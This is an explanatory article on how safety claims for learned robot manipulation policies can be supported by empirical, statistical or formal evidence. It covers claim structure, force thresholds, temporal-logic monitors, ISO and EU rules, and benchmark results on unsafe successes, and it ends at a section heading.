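# Safety guarantees for robot manipulation: heuristic, statistical and formal evidence

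## How manipulation robots can cause harm, and what can support a claim of safety

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by machines, such as grasping, lifting, carrying, inserting, wiping and pouring. A manipulation robot usually has one or two jointed arms, each with a gripper or hand, as well as cameras and sensors that measure joint positions. For decades engineers built such robots for one narrow task at a time. Since about late 2023, companies and research groups have invested heavily in robots that take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and use a large neural network to compute the movements from camera images.

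Nobody specifies those movements in advance, so they can't be inspected before the robot moves. Anyone who claims such a robot is safe must instead rely on test results, a bound on the probability of harm, or a mathematical proof about part of the system. How well each of these supports the claim depends on how the robot produces its actions and how it fails.

### From demonstrations to actions

A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings and an instruction into actions. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which it runs. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and new sensor readings feed the next decision. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout (many papers write "trial" or "episode"). Some information that matters for safety never reaches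 the policy. A camera image shows an object's shape but leaves its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain, and the reaching arm may block the camera's view of the object.

Mathematically, a policy is a conditional probability distribution. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write it as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

which is the probability of action $a_t$ at time step $t$, given all observations $o$ up to that moment and the written instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

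Most current policies come from behaviour cloning, a form of training by imitation. People steer the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records what the sensors measured and what the operator did. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\, l_i\right)$$

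where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $T_i$ is the number of time steps in demonstration $i$, and $l_i$ is the instruction that goes with it. The formula has no term for force, damage or injury. Whatever caution the policy shows, it has from the demonstrators. Demonstrations also tend to go well, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robot manipulation, warn that a policy trained mainly on successes may never acquire the ability to stop, to ask, or to recover from a failure.

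A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Li and colleagues divide it into three parts: a visual encoder that converts the images into numerical features, a language model that combines those features with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into commands. One popular method of building a VLA is to take a model already trained on images and text, reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to represent movements, and continue training it on recordings of human operators. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for research on the risks of such robots, describes this method in its white paper *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. For OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, the final training stage used 970,000 recorded episodes.

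Other decoders produce continuous motion. A diffusion decoder refines random noise into an action over several passes. A flow-matching decoder also starts from noise, but it follows a learned differential equation to the action, usually in fewer passes.

Many VLAs output a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk, and the robot executes the chunk before the policy processes another image. This makes the motion smoother and reduces computation, but if a cup begins to slip just after a chunk starts, the policy cannot respond until the chunk ends.

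### Why two rollouts of one policy differ

An industrial assembly robot that repeats a motion plan should move almost identically every time. *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with diffusion policies, whose paths vary from run to run because they depend on random starting noise. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), this noise is the only source of randomness in a policy that uses the sampling method now standard in robotics. In the paper's test task, a robot must reach a finish line past three levels of obstacles, and the demonstrations covered two ways of doing so. The trained policy often moved in other, unwanted ways, and 300 different noise vectors, each held constant through a rollout, produced a broad spread of paths. Policies that output actions as vocabulary entries vary similarly when they sample each entry from the model's output distribution.

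A robot can take different paths and still reach the same outcome. *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) tested a policy that draws random noise for predicted video as well as for actions. The policy was run eight times from each of 30 situations, varying only the video noise. All eight rollouts succeeded in 25 situations and all eight failed in one. In the other four, the video noise alone determined whether a rollout succeeded or failed.

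Real hardware adds its own variation, since an object never sits in exactly the same place twice and light, friction and motors all drift. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports twelve tests of this variation on a low-cost arm. In each test, the arm ran one saved policy twice over the same ten object placements. The two scores differed by an average of two successes out of ten, and 40 of the 120 repeated placements had a different outcome the second time. If every rollout had been an independent draw at the average success rate, about 44 would have differed. Since 40 is close to 44, a success at one placement was little help in predicting whether the next attempt there would succeed.

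Simulators can remove nearly all of this variation. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark, replayed 293 runs without changing anything; 283 matched the original to the last bit, and 290 kept the outcome of every instruction. Runs on a physical robot cannot be replayed this way. These experiments counted task success, not harm, so they do not show how much the rate of dangerous events varies. Still, one harmless rollout is very little evidence that the next will be harmless, so a safety claim about a learned policy has to cover the whole spread of its possible rollouts.

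### How a small error becomes a harm

Gao and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. If the gripper closes without securing the cup, the position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for that cup, or the arm may have moved late. An engineer cannot tell which from the missed grasp alone.

A smaller error can cause harm later in the task. If the position estimate is off by a centimetre, the fingers may close on the rim of the cup instead of its body. The robot lifts the cup at a tilt and carries on, and at this point a success score would not show a problem. Half a minute later, the arm lowers the cup onto a drying rack. Because the cup hangs lower than it did in the demonstrations, it touches the rack while the arm is still pushing down, and the force rises until something cracks. The wet rim could also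 slip out of the fingers on the way to the rack. If a person then bends to pick up the fallen cup, the arm could hit their head as it finishes its current chunk of movement.

Kim and colleagues regard the delay between an error and its visible effect as the characteristic danger of long tasks. An error can begin as a misreading of the instruction or the scene, pass unnoticed through the plan and the policy, and become apparent only when the robot touches something. Risk can accumulate in this way even when each step looks competent.

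Their survey defines safety as preventing, detecting and mitigating failures that can cause physical harm, damage objects, violate a stated constraint, or leave the robot unable to recover the task. It divides safety into four kinds, and the cup can illustrate each.

- Physical safety concerns harm to people, the robot, the objects it handles and its surroundings. The cracked cup and the blow to the head belong here.
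- Procedural safety concerns the order of steps, their preconditions, and whether the robot stays in states it can recover from. Lifting before the grasp is secure violates a precondition, even on the days when nothing breaks.
- Operational safety means avoiding states in which the robot should no longer continue on its own. An arm that keeps moving after its load has fallen and somebody has stepped in is in such a state.
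- Semantic safety concerns hazardous instructions, misread goals, omitted constraints, and uses that an object does not really offer. A robot that takes a cup of hot tea for an empty one, and tips it out over someone's hand, fails here before any question of grip or force arises.

One bad rollout can involve all four kinds, as in the cup example, although Kim and colleagues call them orthogonal. The division is still useful for reading evidence, because a test of one kind is little evidence about the others. For example, a robot that refuses every dangerous instruction may still grip too hard. The survey leaves out deliberate attacks, such as tampered training data or malicious prompts, and treats them as a matter of security. Li and colleagues cover these attacks at length.

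### Reliability and robustness are different properties

A robot can be reliable, robust or safe without having the other two properties. Reliability is how consistently it completes its task. Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits.

A robot that is meant to place a cup on a rack, but detects a poor grasp, puts the cup back and stops, has failed safely. Another robot might place the cup on the rack intact after pressing hard enough to injure a finger, had one been there. That rollout is an unsafe success, because the robot completed the task but a harmful event occurred along the way. An ordinary success rate counts it as a success like any other.

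Success rates also don't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical published rates for general-purpose robot models at around 80 to 90 percent in controlled benchmarks. The remaining 10 to 20 percent includes attempts where the robot froze and attempts where it broke something fragile or could have hit a person. A developer who halves the failure rate may have eliminated only freezes, leaving dangerous failures as frequent as before.

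Kim and colleagues count robustness as safety evidence only when the disturbances or the measurements are explicitly linked to a hazard, such as collision, excessive force or failed recovery. For example, a test showing that dim light barely lowers a policy's success rate is evidence of capability, and at most indirect support for safety. If the testers also record contact force in dim light and compare it with a limit, the same rollouts provide evidence about a hazard. This strict rule rightly excludes much of what robotics papers present as "safe", because a policy can remain equally successful under disturbance while pushing harder to complete the task.

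### Three grades of support

Kim and colleagues sort safety evidence into three grades. They place each paper in the highest grade that its own analysis or tests directly support.

Empirical evidence consists of observed behaviour, in simulation, on a dataset, in a benchmark or in a case study, with no proof and no bound on the probability of failure. A safety measure with only this kind of support is an empirical heuristic. *SafeManip* (2026) is a careful example. It tested ten policies and training variants on simulated household and tabletop tasks, with 50 rollouts per task, and used a monitor to check each rollout against safety rules about what must happen when. The results describe how those policies behaved on those tasks. More rollouts would make the description more precise but would not by themselves raise the grade of evidence. A higher grade requires stating what the sample represents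 and deriving a bound from it.

Statistical evidence supports a claim about the probability of a safety-relevant event. An invented example is, "With 95 percent confidence, contact force exceeds 30 newtons in at most one rollout in a hundred, provided that future rollouts come from the same distribution as the tested ones." Because the claim depends on that condition, the test no longer supports the one-in-a-hundred figure if the robot is moved to a kitchen unlike those tested, though the figure may still be true.

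Formal evidence uses a theorem, a certificate or a logical check to derive a definite conclusion from explicit assumptions. The survey's examples include controllers built on control barrier functions. Such a function sets a condition on the motor commands. If the condition holds at every moment, the modelled system stays inside a permitted set of states. Researchers have used this to keep contact force below a limit. If the real surface is stiffer than the modelled one, the force may exceed the limit even though the theorem remains true. Kim and colleagues call this mismatch between model and world the abstraction gap and consider it inevitable.

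A higher grade of evidence does not always make a claim more useful. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes the trade-off for neural policies. Formal verification can give rigorous guarantees, but whether it applies often depends on the network's architecture, the system model and the complexity of the conditions under study. Simulation testing handles complicated systems better, but its conclusions are only as good as the coverage of the sampled conditions. It also matters which part of the robot the evidence concerns. A formal proof that a plan's steps are in a permitted order, for example, does not show how hard the gripper will squeeze.

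Using these grades, Kim and colleagues conclude that the manipulation literature is "rich in empirical heuristics but relatively thin in formal or statistically grounded safety claims". Their map of the field lists nine families of safety mechanism, from interpreting the instruction to regulating contact. Five rest on empirical evidence alone. The other four also have formal evidence, and three of those have statistical evidence as well. Physical contact, where a robot does its damage, has formal and empirical evidence but no statistical evidence.

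This finding is the qualitative judgement of one survey. The team chose papers for their relevance to its framework and did not attempt an exhaustive count, so the finding does not give a percentage of the literature. Some of the papers are recent preprints whose results may change. However, few papers reached the upper grades, even though a paper needs only one well-supported formal or statistical claim to rise above the lowest.

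The survey's collection of papers also ends in April 2026, and stronger claims have appeared since. In June, Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) described *X-Safe*, a safeguard for robot arms that computes safe regions around the arm's current joint positions and restricts the policy to actions within them. They claim "formal probabilistic guarantees" against collision, and report that tests on two kinds of robot with three policies, in simulation and on hardware, agreed with the claim. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions, this guarantee would count as statistical evidence, however rigorous the derivation, because its conclusion is a probability. The safeguard also addresses only collisions, so it would not stop a gripper from crushing a cup it was told to pick up.

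## What a safety claim must state, and how strict it must be

X-Safe states which event its safety claim covers, so a reader can tell what the claim leaves out. No test could contradict a claim like "Our method makes the robot safer", because it doesn't specify which robot, which harm, how often, or compared with what.

This example uses an imaginary tabletop arm that hands mugs to people, and all the figures given for it are invented. A learned policy picks a mug off the table, carries it to a person's open hand, waits until the person has hold of it, and opens the gripper. A wrist sensor measures how hard the gripper and mug press against whatever they touch, with a hundred readings a second. A safety filter between the policy and the motors changes or blocks commands that could lead to a forbidden state. The arm can still pinch fingers against the table, drop the mug on a foot, or deliver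 it full of scalding tea.

### The parts that can turn out false

A complete statistical claim about the arm has seven parts, and each can be wrong on its own.

| Part | For the mug-handing arm | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System version | One set of policy weights, one arm, a two-finger gripper with rubber pads, a wrist force sensor, version 3 of the filter | Someone retrains the policy or fits harder pads |
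| Operating domain | Seated adults, twenty kinds of empty mug, one table, indoor light, with test cases drawn at random | Testers chose the easy mugs, or users fill them |
| Harmful event | Force on the person above 30 newtons for three consecutive samples | The sensor reads low, or misses contact with the forearm |
| Exposure | Per attempted handover | The count includes attempts in which the arm never moved |
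| Bound | At most 4 in 100 | The true rate is higher |
| Confidence | 95 percent | The statistical method gives a false bound more than one time in twenty |
| Assumptions | Later handovers resemble the tested ones, and one handover does not affect the next | The rubber pads wear smooth after a month |

The system version goes out of date fastest. Retraining can change every movement even if the average score stays the same, and new gripper pads change the friction that a good grasp depends on. The survey by Kim and colleagues lists "embodiment-aware revalidation", meaning new checks when the robot's body changes, among its research directions. That suggests developers have no settled way to decide how much of the old evidence still applies after the gripper is changed.

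An operating domain needs a list of conditions and a rule for drawing cases from it. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies both for a simulated household benchmark. It has 200 base tasks and four variations of each, which change the target object's appearance, its location, the background or the wording of the instruction, making 1,000 scenarios in total. No scenario combines two changes, though a robot in a real kitchen may well encounter a strange mug in a strange place. An average over the scenarios also depends on the mix the designers chose, which will differ from the mix in a household.

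The definition of a harmful event needs a measurable quantity, a limit, and a rule about responsibility. Peng and colleagues don't count a violation against the policy if it was present before the policy touched a task object. The mug arm needs a similar rule for a person who walks into it while it is standing still. A claim about the policy can reasonably leave that case out, but a claim about the whole installation should include it because the person is bruised either way.

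The unit of counting, or exposure, can change a result more than any improvement to the robot. Before any training on the benchmark's demonstrations, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested appeared safe in 78 to 83 percent of rollouts. Many of these rollouts were harmless only because the robot never engaged with the objects. When it did engage, it broke a safety rule in 30 to 54 percent of rollouts. For one policy, π0.5, extra training raised engagement from 41 to 84 percent of rollouts and cut violations from 54 to 21 percent of engaged rollouts. Multiplying these figures gives about 22 violations per hundred total rollouts before training and about 18 after. A developer could therefore report that training cut the violation rate by three-fifths if only engaged rollouts are counted, or by one-fifth if all rollouts are.

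Counting harm per hour can rank two arms differently from counting it per handover. If the mug arm makes 60 handovers an hour and one in a hundred is harmful, it causes 0.6 harmful events an hour. A slower version might make 20 handovers an hour with two in a hundred harmful, or 0.4 harmful events an hour. The slower arm is more likely to harm each person who takes a mug from it, but it causes fewer harmful events in a working day. Both units are valid, but if a claim doesn't state which one it uses, the developer can later choose the one that makes the arm look safer.

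### Three logical forms

Formal, statistical and empirical claims combine the parts differently. Let $\tau$ be one rollout, and let $H(\tau)$ equal 1 if the rollout includes the harmful event and 0 otherwise.

A formal claim rules out any violation, for every state in a set, under a model:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall d \in D,\ \forall t \in [0,T]:\quad x_M(t;\,x_0,d) \notin B$$

Here $X_0$ is the set of permitted starting states, $D$ the set of permitted disturbances, and $B$ the set of forbidden states. The term $x_M(t;\,x_0,d)$ is the state that model $M$ predicts at time $t$. A single permitted combination of starting state and disturbance that leads into $B$ refutes the claim. The claim has no confidence level because it is not based on a sample.

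A statistical claim limits how often the event happens:

$$\Pr_{\tau \sim P}\left[H(\tau)=1\right] \le p \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\alpha$$

$P$ is the distribution of rollouts in the operating domain. The confidence describes the method that produced $p$. If testers repeated the whole study many times and computed a new $p$ each time, the inequality would hold in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the studies. People often misread 95 percent confidence to mean that 95 percent of handovers are safe. A single harmful handover does not refute the claim, because any $p$ above zero allows some harmful handovers.

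An empirical claim is a count of $k$ events in $n$ rollouts:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\tau_i) = k$$

It describes the past, and it is false only if somebody miscounted or mismeasured.

The claim "our method makes the robot safer" can take each of these forms. If the method is the safety filter, the claim as a count is "Force on the person exceeded 30 newtons for three consecutive samples in 3 of 200 handovers with the filter and in 11 of 200 without it." The claim must include the count without the filter because "safer" is a comparison. Without that baseline, nobody can separate the filter's effect from the policy's.

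The statistical version is "With 95 percent confidence, at most 4 percent of handovers in the stated domain include the event when the filter is on." The observed rate is 1.5 percent (three events in 200 rollouts), and the bound is higher to allow for the small sample. At the same confidence and observed rate, a tighter bound would need more rollouts. This version also no longer compares handovers with and without the filter. To keep the word "safer", the developer would have to show with stated confidence that the rate is lower with the filter than without it.

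For the formal version, a simple model treats the person's hand as a spring and assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact. The arm's kinetic energy then goes into compressing the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k_s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{m k_s}$$

where $m$ is the effective moving mass, $v$ the speed at contact, $k_s$ the stiffness of the hand and $F$ the peak force. If the filter keeps the speed at or below 0.15 metres per second, the mass is at most 1.5 kilograms and the stiffness at most 25,000 newtons per metre, then $F$ is at most about 29 newtons. The claim becomes: "With the filter on, no contact within these limits exceeds 30 newtons." This proof covers infinitely many contacts, which no test could. But fingers trapped against the table edge might be twice as stiff, and the same formula then gives 41 newtons.

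The more useful version for the person reaching for the mug is the one whose assumption developers can defend more convincingly, either the stiffness limit in the formal version or the sampling in the statistical one.

### How the threshold changes the score

The force-constrained success rate is one way to add harm to the usual success rate. It is the share of rollouts that complete the task and stay within a force limit. For the mug arm, a handover fails the force test if the reading exceeds 30 newtons for three consecutive samples. Requiring three samples prevents a single noisy reading, or the click of a mug against a ring, from failing a rollout.

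Even this rule is incomplete without a sampling rate. Three samples span 20 milliseconds at 100 readings a second but only 2 milliseconds at 1,000, so a sharp tap that passes at the lower rate can fail at the higher one. Smoothing the signal before the test lowers short peaks, so a tap that would have failed can pass.

Suppose two policies each complete 90 of 100 handovers. Policy A is usually gentle but occasionally shoves hard. Policy B usually presses with moderate force and never shoves.

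| Force rule | Policy A: successes within the rule | Policy B: successes within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| At most 50 N, three-sample rule | 82 | 90 |
| At most 30 N, three-sample rule | 80 | 84 |
| At most 30 N, every sample | 74 | 71 |
| At most 20 N, three-sample rule | 76 | 41 |

Every row uses the same recordings, but the better policy changes. At 30 newtons, B does better under the three-sample rule, while A does better if every sample counts. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the recordings can therefore choose which policy wins. Fixing the rule before the test prevents this, and publishing the full force recordings lets others apply their own limit.

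A limit should also be based on the harm it is meant to prevent. Thirty newtons spread across a palm is a firm push, but the same force through the chipped rim of a mug can cut skin because the pressure is far higher. A robot handing over the mug can also meet every force rule in the table and still spill tea into the person's lap.

### A formula for force and time

Rules about several conditions in sequence are easy to write ambiguously in English. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and Peng and colleagues use a version of it for rollouts of finite length. Their safety rules need mainly two operators. The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\mathbf{W}$, called "weak until", links two conditions: the first must hold until the second does, or for the whole rollout if the second never does. For the mug arm, the rule "keep the gripper closed until the person has hold of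 the mug" becomes

$$\text{closed}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{held}$$

Software converts each rule into a small state machine and advances it at every step of the rollout. A violation puts the machine into a reject state that it cannot leave, so the record shows the step at which the rule failed. The monitor never intervenes, which keeps the safety verdict separate from the task result. In the benchmark, 6 to 21 percent of successful rollouts broke a rule. A rollout can also follow the rule and fail the task, since an arm that grips the mug forever satisfies the formula above. A safety rule of this kind needs a success measure beside it, because a policy that does nothing would otherwise score best.

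These verdicts are yes or no. Signal temporal logic extends the notation to measured quantities and time intervals, and it can return a number as well. The mug arm's force rule is

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,N-2]}\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,2]}\ (f \le 30)$$

where $f$ is the force in newtons and $N$ is the number of the last sample, counting from zero. The operator $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}$ means "now or within the next two samples". The formula therefore requires that every run of three consecutive samples contains at least one reading of 30 newtons or less, which is the same as saying that three in a row never exceed the limit.

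The number is the robustness score. To compute it, replace the comparison $f \le 30$ by the margin $30-f$, replace "at some sample" by a maximum, and replace "at every sample" by a minimum:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le N-2}\ \ \max_{t \le s \le t+2}\ (30 - f_s)$$

Six readings of 12, 28, 34, 36, 29 and 18 newtons contain four runs of three consecutive readings. The best margins below the 30-newton limit in those runs are 18, 2, 1 and 12 newtons. The smallest of these is the score, so the handover satisfies the rule by 1 newton. If the fifth reading had been 31 instead of 29, the third run would have had a best margin of −1, and the handover would have failed the rule by 1 newton. A positive score means that the rollout satisfied the rule, and a negative score means that it did not. A score of zero means that the reading that determines the score is exactly at the limit.

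The score distinguishes a policy that passes by 15 newtons from one that passes by 1, even though neither has a recorded failure. This makes it useful for finding near misses and for guiding a search towards dangerous cases. However, it is not a probability. A set of handovers with an average margin of 15 newtons can still include a few that fail badly. Scores for rules that mix quantities are also hard to interpret, because a margin of 2 newtons and a margin of 2 centimetres are not on the same scale.

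Some hazards cannot be written as formulas. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on collision, joint position and force from rules that depend on context, such as not pouring coffee too fast or not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. It argues that robots in open-ended settings meet too many combinations of task and situation for anyone to specify them all in advance. This is a strong objection to calling a robot safe without qualification, but a weaker one to a claim about a single named event, which can still be true and useful. The developer of the mug arm needs a separate claim about hot liquid and should not treat a good result on force as a substitute for it.

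### What official rules demand

Official rules fix some parts of a claim and leave others to the manufacturer. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers the robot itself in Part 1 and its integration into a workplace in Part 2. The scope of the current edition of Part 2 excludes household products, service robots to which the public has access, and any use where the public or non-working adults can reach the machine (ISO, 2025). The standard is therefore relevant to the mug arm if it hands mugs to packers in a pottery, but not if it works in a living room.

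ISO's (2025) contents list for Part 2 includes a clause on assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and operators. It also lists safety functions, which are protections provided by the control system, such as monitoring a speed limit or checking that a stopped robot stays still. These functions work alongside whatever program moves the arm, so they can protect people whether that program is a learned policy or a conventional one.

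ISO/TS 15066 limits contact force and pressure for each region of the body (ISO, 2016). This technical specification, which ISO confirmed as current in 2022, covers collaborative industrial robots, which share a workspace with people. It also excludes non-industrial robots. For steady pressing or clamping, engineers commonly quote 140 newtons for the hand and fingers and 65 newtons for the face, with higher values for brief impacts on the hand. By these figures, the mug arm's 30 newtons is cautious for a hand and less so for a face. Such limits can set the threshold for a harmful event, but they don't provide a tested rate at which a learned policy stays below it.

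In Europe, manufacturers will also have to follow the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. A July 2026 law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended it without changing that date. The Machinery Regulation does not cover machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably include many of the robots in published papers.

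The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. A manufacturer must determine the limits of the machine's use, including misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. It must then identify hazards, estimate the severity and probability of injuries, and eliminate or reduce the risks. These steps cover the operating domain, the harmful event and an estimate of its probability, but not a confidence level. For the mug arm, somebody filling the mug before the handover is surely predictable, so testing only with empty mugs would leave a gap in the risk assessment.

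Some requirements fit the example closely. Manufacturers must design control systems with particular attention to preventing a held object from falling. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not cause actions beyond the defined task and movement space. The clauses on control systems and on contact with moving parts set no force limit or acceptable failure rate, so manufacturers have to look for these numbers in technical standards.

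The law also requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely. A digital change after sale can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. New policy weights could meet these conditions, though many updates would not.

Machine learning triggers specific conformity-assessment procedures only where it performs a safety function. The European Union lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and embedded systems of the same kind. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body with a European focus, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of an AI device that affects safety. A learned hand detector that stops the mug arm could therefore fall into the listed category,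 but the policy that delivers mugs would not fall into it just because it is a neural network. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a network whose weights stay fixed after sale.

The European Union has instructed the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, through secondary legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, nobody can tell whether they will require a statistical bound on a learned policy's behaviour.

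ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of average frequencies for dangerous failures, meaning failures that could leave the function unable to protect people.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures of the safety function per hour |
|---|---|
| a | From $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ |
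| b | From $3\times10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ |
| c | From $10^{-6}$ to below $3\times10^{-6}$ |
| d | From $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ |
| e | Below $10^{-7}$ |

Suppose the mug arm has a separate circuit that cuts motor power when the wrist force passes 100 newtons, and that this protective stop meets level d. Engineers calculate from component reliability, circuit structure and fault detection that dangerous failures of the stop occur less than once in a million hours of operation. This figure covers only the stop, but a seller could easily quote it for the whole robot.

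A safety function's failure rate measures how often that function fails, not how often a learned policy causes harm. A stop circuit won't trip when the policy makes the robot press a person's hand with 60 newtons, because that force is below its trigger, and it doesn't protect anyone from hot tea. If the robot makes 60 handovers an hour and one in a hundred is harmful, people suffer 0.6 harmful events an hour even if the stop circuit never fails.

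To connect the two rates, a developer needs at least

$$r_{\text{harm}} = r_{\text{demand}} \cdot q + r_{\text{missed}}$$

where $r_{\text{demand}}$ is how often per hour the policy creates a danger that should trigger the stop, and $q$ is the probability that the stop fails or acts too late to prevent harm. The last term, $r_{\text{missed}}$, is the hourly rate of harmful events that never trigger it. The performance level helps to estimate one contribution to $q$, the failure of the stop itself. How often the policy creates danger, and how often it causes harm below the trigger, depend on the policy's behaviour in its operating domain, and no calculation about the stop circuit can supply them.

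## Benchmark scores: what most safety work reports, and why

Researchers usually estimate how often a policy creates danger by running it on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of simulated tasks with software that records when the policy breaks a safety rule. A typical result is that a new policy broke a rule in 18 percent of rollouts and an older policy did so in 28 percent. Such results make up most of the empirical evidence that Kim and colleagues found so common in the manipulation literature.

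### How a benchmark produces a score

Benchmark designers build scenes in a physics simulator and fix the starting positions of the robot and every object. For each scene, they write an instruction and a success test, such as "the bowl is on the plate". A safety benchmark adds a test for harm, which may check contact force, the tilt of a held cup, or whether the robot moved something it should have left alone. Researchers then run several policies through the same scenes and compare the average results with a baseline, often the same policy before they added a safety measure.

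Many papers report the harm as a cumulative cost. Each step of a rollout has a cost $c$, which is zero if the step breaks no rule and positive if it does, and the cumulative cost of the rollout is the sum

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the scene and $a_t$ the robot's action at step $t$. The published figure is usually the average of $C$ over all rollouts.

The safe-success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task without any violation:

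$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\,\bigl(1 - H(\tau_i)\bigr)$$

Here $R(\tau_i)$ equals 1 if rollout $i$ completes the task, and $H(\tau_i)$ equals 1 if it includes a harmful event, as before.

Cumulative cost and safe-success rate can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose two policies each complete 100 tasks on a table with a vase, and each step of contact with the vase adds 1 to the cumulative cost. Policy A touches the vase for 50 steps in each of two tasks, for a total of 100. Policy B touches it for one step in each of 40 tasks, for a total of 40. B has the lower cumulative cost, but its safe-success rate is 60 percent and A's is 98 percent.

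Like an ordinary success rate, a safe-success rate does not separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. Peng and colleagues separate them by reporting safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures.

### How often a success is an unsafe success

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety rules to two existing benchmarks that measure task success, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). It leaves the scenes and success tests unchanged and applies the rules to recorded rollouts. The main limits are 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object that is not part of the task, 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transit, and 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint. Other rules cover slipping grasps and contact between parts of the arm. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt rule does not apply when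 the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

The team scored 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, across 22,500 rollouts. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies completed more than 90 percent of their tasks, but each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of its rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, 38 to 56 percent of each policy's successes were unsafe.

Success is still correlated with safety. In a pool of 18,000 rollouts, 58 percent of the failures included a violation, compared with 22 percent of the successes. But success rate is a poor guide for choosing the safer policy on a given set of tasks. Five of the kitchen policies were tested from identical starting conditions. Their success rates ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 percent, while the share of rollouts without a violation ranged only from 48.9 to 52.0 percent. The most successful policy had almost twice as many unsafe successes as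 the least successful one.

The size of the problem depends on the force limit. Fan and colleagues rescored the same recordings with a stricter limit and a looser one.

| Force limit | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 N (default) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |

The default force limit of 200 newtons comes from ISO/TS 15066, whose limits are for contact with people, although the simulated scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues describe it as a stand-in, not a certification threshold. Doubling the displacement limit left the safest policy in first place in all five groups of tasks, but raising the force limit to 500 newtons changed the leader, or produced a tie, in all five.

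Most excessive forces in the LIBERO recordings were also very brief. In a typical rollout that broke the force rule, the longest excess lasted one control step, or 50 milliseconds. An object the robot pushed too far typically stayed out of place for 42 steps. A cumulative cost of 1 per step would therefore be about forty times as high for a nudged bowl as for a hard blow.

Short force peaks are also the least reliable readings, because the physics engine calculates contact once per step and smooths out brief impacts. When the team counted only forces that stayed over the limit for at least two steps, 64 percent of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared, along with 30 percent of those in the kitchens. Even so, 26 to 46 percent of the kitchen successes remained unsafe. Doubtful single-step readings therefore explain only part of the gap between success and safety.

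Peng and colleagues built new tasks in which a policy can succeed unsafely or fail safely. Their rate of unsafe success, 6 to 21 percent, is low compared with the kitchen figures, but the policies seldom succeeded at all. After training on demonstrations that a monitor had checked for safety, the best policy succeeded safely 29.8 percent of the time and the worst 7.5 percent. No policy exceeded 2 percent in two of the six task families, which were putting an object into a drawer without toppling anything and wiping out a dirty container before pouring in food.

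Two of the trained policies, π0 and π0.5, look about equal on success rate, at 32.0 and 31.8 percent of tasks completed, but π0 broke rules in 23.8 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5 percent. The violation rate of a third policy, SmolVLA, rose from 16.8 to 37.3 percent after the safety-checked training because the robot engaged with objects far more often. Among the rollouts in which it did engage, the violation rate fell.

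### Training a policy to lower the count

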